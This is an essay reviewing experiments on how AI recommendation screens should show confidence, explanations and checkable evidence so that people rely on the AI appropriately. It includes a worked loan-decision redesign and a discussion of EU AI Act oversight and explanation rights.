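A designer should start with a plain screen that shows the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and add an explanation only for a definite purpose. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, none of the explanations tested did better than the recommendation and confidence alone, and pooled analyses found little or no average gain in accuracy from explanations. This is strong evidence for starting with the plain screen, but weaker evidence for never adding explanations, because they have helped in some cases.

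### Whether to explain at all

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests finding those cases with a pilot in which people work without explanations. The designer can then choose explanations that supply the information people failed to use. The suggestion comes from a reanalysis of earlier experiments, and the researchers don't report having tried it.

The confidence score on the plain screen has to be calibrated, so that predictions with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested such a score with 72 people. Participants used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. They answered alone and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them also read how many times out of ten the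 AI was right about similar people.

People who saw the AI's confidence score chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. People who did not see the score relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The evidence for this difference is strong (p < .001), and the pattern held even for people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

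But the confidence score did not make people's final answers more accurate. People already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and they could not improve on its answers when its confidence was low, because the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level (75% overall, against their 65%). A confidence score can show people when to doubt the AI, but this only helps if they have another way to find the answer, such as asking for another document.

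Zhang and colleagues also tested a chart showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction. People who saw it relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels, like those who saw no score. Only nine people saw the chart, so this is very weak evidence against it.

People also follow certainty scores that don't indicate whether the AI is right. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They chose claims on which the AI was wrong as often at high certainty as at low. Participants still used its verdict 62.6% of the time when the displayed certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The AI called one claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty", which would mean the claim was more likely true than false if the figure were read as a probability. Designers should check a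 score against known outcomes before they display it, and leave it out if it fails that check.

### What the explanation should contain

If people need more than a score, the best-supported addition is evidence that they can check. In their experiment with the fictitious assistant Theta, Kim and colleagues attached three links to half of the answers. The last two columns below use the formula for final accuracy in a two-choice task, and the 90% column assumes that people would react to a better AI in the same way:

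| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Final accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Paragraph | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Paragraph and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they were given links. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a significant difference between the two effects (p = .002). Adding a paragraph to the links raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. By these figures, links alone lead to better decisions if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with a paragraph lead to better decisions if it is right more often than that.

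The links in the study went to real and mostly accurate pages, which a product can't guarantee. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused all of that difference. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so bad links could do harm.

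Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, one explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and they arose by chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a designer should not remove contradictions to make the text read better. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight them, though they did not test this.

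More people seem to read evidence when it is on the same screen. Warren and colleagues placed two documents behind boxes next to each verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people opened none. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read which passages had made the AI more or less certain:

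| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. The experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the explanations would have had without it. Each group judged only about 280 wrong verdicts, so a change smaller than roughly 12 points could have gone undetected. Participants could also choose more research without having to do any, which made it easy not to accept the AI's verdict.

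The explanations reduced reading. Without one, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. This is a good reason to place the evidence above the explanatory paragraph, or to leave the paragraph out. The documents should also name their sources. The researchers removed the names to avoid bias, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and some trusted a document more because it contained numbers.

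In early trials of the same study, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI, but a fact-checking service might want its users to read the documents themselves.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A more radical design drops the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always gives you an answer, even when unsure, and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and tells you what counts for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Miller proposes systems more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

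In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system marks the three most likely without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer). The system then lists the evidence for it, including the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, such as itching and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can do the same for the other two. This design follows research on experts, who tend to pick a few likely options by intuition and then test them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who did best picked a diagnosis early and looked for evidence against it.

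*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the most favourable test of showing evidence without a recommendation. In the study, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using a model that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's recommendation with reasons. Another group saw no recommendation but could compare the evidence for and against each price range. The evidence group chose the model's price less often when it was wrong (53.3%, against 73.9% with a recommendation) and slightly less often when it was right (75.6%, against 82.2%), so they were better at telling when the model was right. They took no longer, and they did modestly better on a score that rewards well-placed confidence (p = .016). However, the evidence can mislead. For one house, all of it pointed to a medium price and everyone in the evidence group chose medium, but the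 true price was high.

Two later experiments were less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median. Some saw only the AI's estimate, while others could click to open evidence for and against. The group that could open the evidence made the least accurate estimates of the study's five groups, worse even than people without AI. The differences were not significant, and four estimates per person are a noisy measure, but there was no sign of a benefit. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round.

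In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a theme linked some of the 16 words in a puzzle. Accuracy did not differ significantly with and without AI recommendations. With recommendations, people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. However, people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral, which is not obviously worse.

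Evaluative AI is therefore a reasonable design to test, but the evidence does not support making it the default. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by someone who is accountable and has time. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a long-term research agenda. A smaller change is to add arguments on both sides to an ordinary recommendation, but in the entrance-exam experiment the effect of doing this was too small to distinguish from chance.

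### When it appears, and for whom

The evidence on timing is mixed. Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong ingredients in the meal experiment, but having participants answer first made no significant difference to accuracy in the skin experiment. A sensible compromise is to show the evidence immediately and withhold the recommendation only when a mistake would be serious or the AI's confidence is low. Hiding the evidence behind a click is a weaker option because many people never click.

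Members of the public need the most protection from fluent explanations, because they were the most easily persuaded by them in the skin experiment and can seldom check them. For professionals, it might be better to describe where the AI tends to fail. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the AI in that experiment did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when photographs had atypical features or unrelated artefacts. With a warning on photographs of the second kind, a doctor would know when to rely on her own judgement, though the experiment did not test such warnings.

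Expertise does not fully protect users from explanations that create an impression of competence. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the puzzles judged them better but required neither more nor less evidence. The participants were lay people with varying knowledge, so the finding may not apply to professionals.

### Redesigning a loan screen

Suppose a self-employed decorator applies for a €12,000 loan. The bank's screen shows "Decline" and explains that her income is irregular, that she earned nothing in February, and that two recent credit applications suggest financial pressure. The explanation is fluent, but it leaves out eight years of rent paid on time. It is also wrong about February, because that month's payment reached her account on 1 March. A loan officer who reads the explanation has no particular reason to open the bank statement.

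The new screen replaces the paragraph with a tested probability of repayment. Below it are the strongest facts for and against lending, each linked to the line in the document it came from. In close cases, the officer sees these facts first and records a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. These are the effects a designer should expect, based on experiments with quite different tasks:

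| Change | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the paragraph with a calibrated score | Slightly fewer, mainly in uncertain cases | Fewer, mainly in uncertain cases | Moderate for the score, weaker for removing the paragraph (from the skin experiment) |
| Link each fact to its document | The same or slightly more | Fewer if a fact is wrong, no change if all are true | Fairly good, from one large experiment on trivia |
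| Show facts on both sides | Slightly fewer | Fewer | Weak, with conflicting results |
| Ask for a provisional decision in close cases | Slightly fewer | Fewer | Mixed |

The link lets the officer see the payment on 1 March. If every fact were correct and the decorator would have repaid anyway, the link would not help, and only the facts on the other side might change the officer's mind. The combined effect of the link and those facts may not equal the sum of their separate effects, so the bank should test the whole screen against the plain one.

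That test is difficult because the bank never learns whether people it turned down would have repaid, so it can't identify all the wrong recommendations to decline. It can use past loans that officers granted against the AI's advice, but those applicants probably looked safer than the others the AI recommended declining.

### What the changes cost

These designs can take time. In the word puzzles, people spent 48.5 seconds on each decision without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who could open evidence took about 10 seconds longer than those who saw only an estimate. Links added half a minute when Theta's answer was wrong. Such delays matter little in a mortgage decision but a lot to someone who checks hundreds of payments an hour.

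Users may also dislike the safer design. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer. When the answer was wrong, participants rated responses with only links 3.90 out of 7 and responses with links and a paragraph 5.44, even though they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw only links. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) similarly warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people to choose between his two friends, Bluster and Prudence, only three preferred Bluster, but people may well choose differently when they are tired or rushed.

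The most serious cost is the rejection of good advice. In the house-price experiment, removing the recommendation lowered agreement with right predictions by 6.6 points and with wrong ones by 20.6. For a two-choice decision with the same effects, the loss and the gain are equal when

6.6 × p = 20.6 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.76.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the change would cause about six mistakes in every 100 of a bank's decisions and prevent two. It would be worthwhile only if each mistake it prevented cost about three times as much as each mistake it caused. This trade-off gets worse as the AI gets more accurate, so designs that encourage doubt are useful mainly in the cases where the AI is least reliable.

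### Explanations for developers and applicants

An explanation that doesn't help the loan officer may still help a developer debug the model. Zhang and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which highlights revealed that a classifier for huskies and wolves was relying on snow in the background. Debugging this way is unreliable, since people find such faults much less easily when nobody has told them what to look for. Miller adds regulatory checks and scientific discovery as purposes that don't depend on improving anyone's decisions.

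People affected by a decision need an explanation in order to contest it. If the decorator learns that the bank counted no income for February, she can send the statement. The explanation has to be faithful, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would lead her to dispute the wrong thing. The bank can send her this explanation after the decision, without showing the officer a persuasive version beforehand.

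European law treats these two readers separately. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the applicant. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation using the system, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit assessment.

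Article 14 covers the officer. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article does not require a written rationale beside each recommendation, and a rationale that led officers to accept more wrong recommendations would work against the article's purpose.

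As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed rules are those in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

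Article 86 is in a later chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. A bank might dispute this, because the rules defining high-risk systems are among those postponed until 2027.
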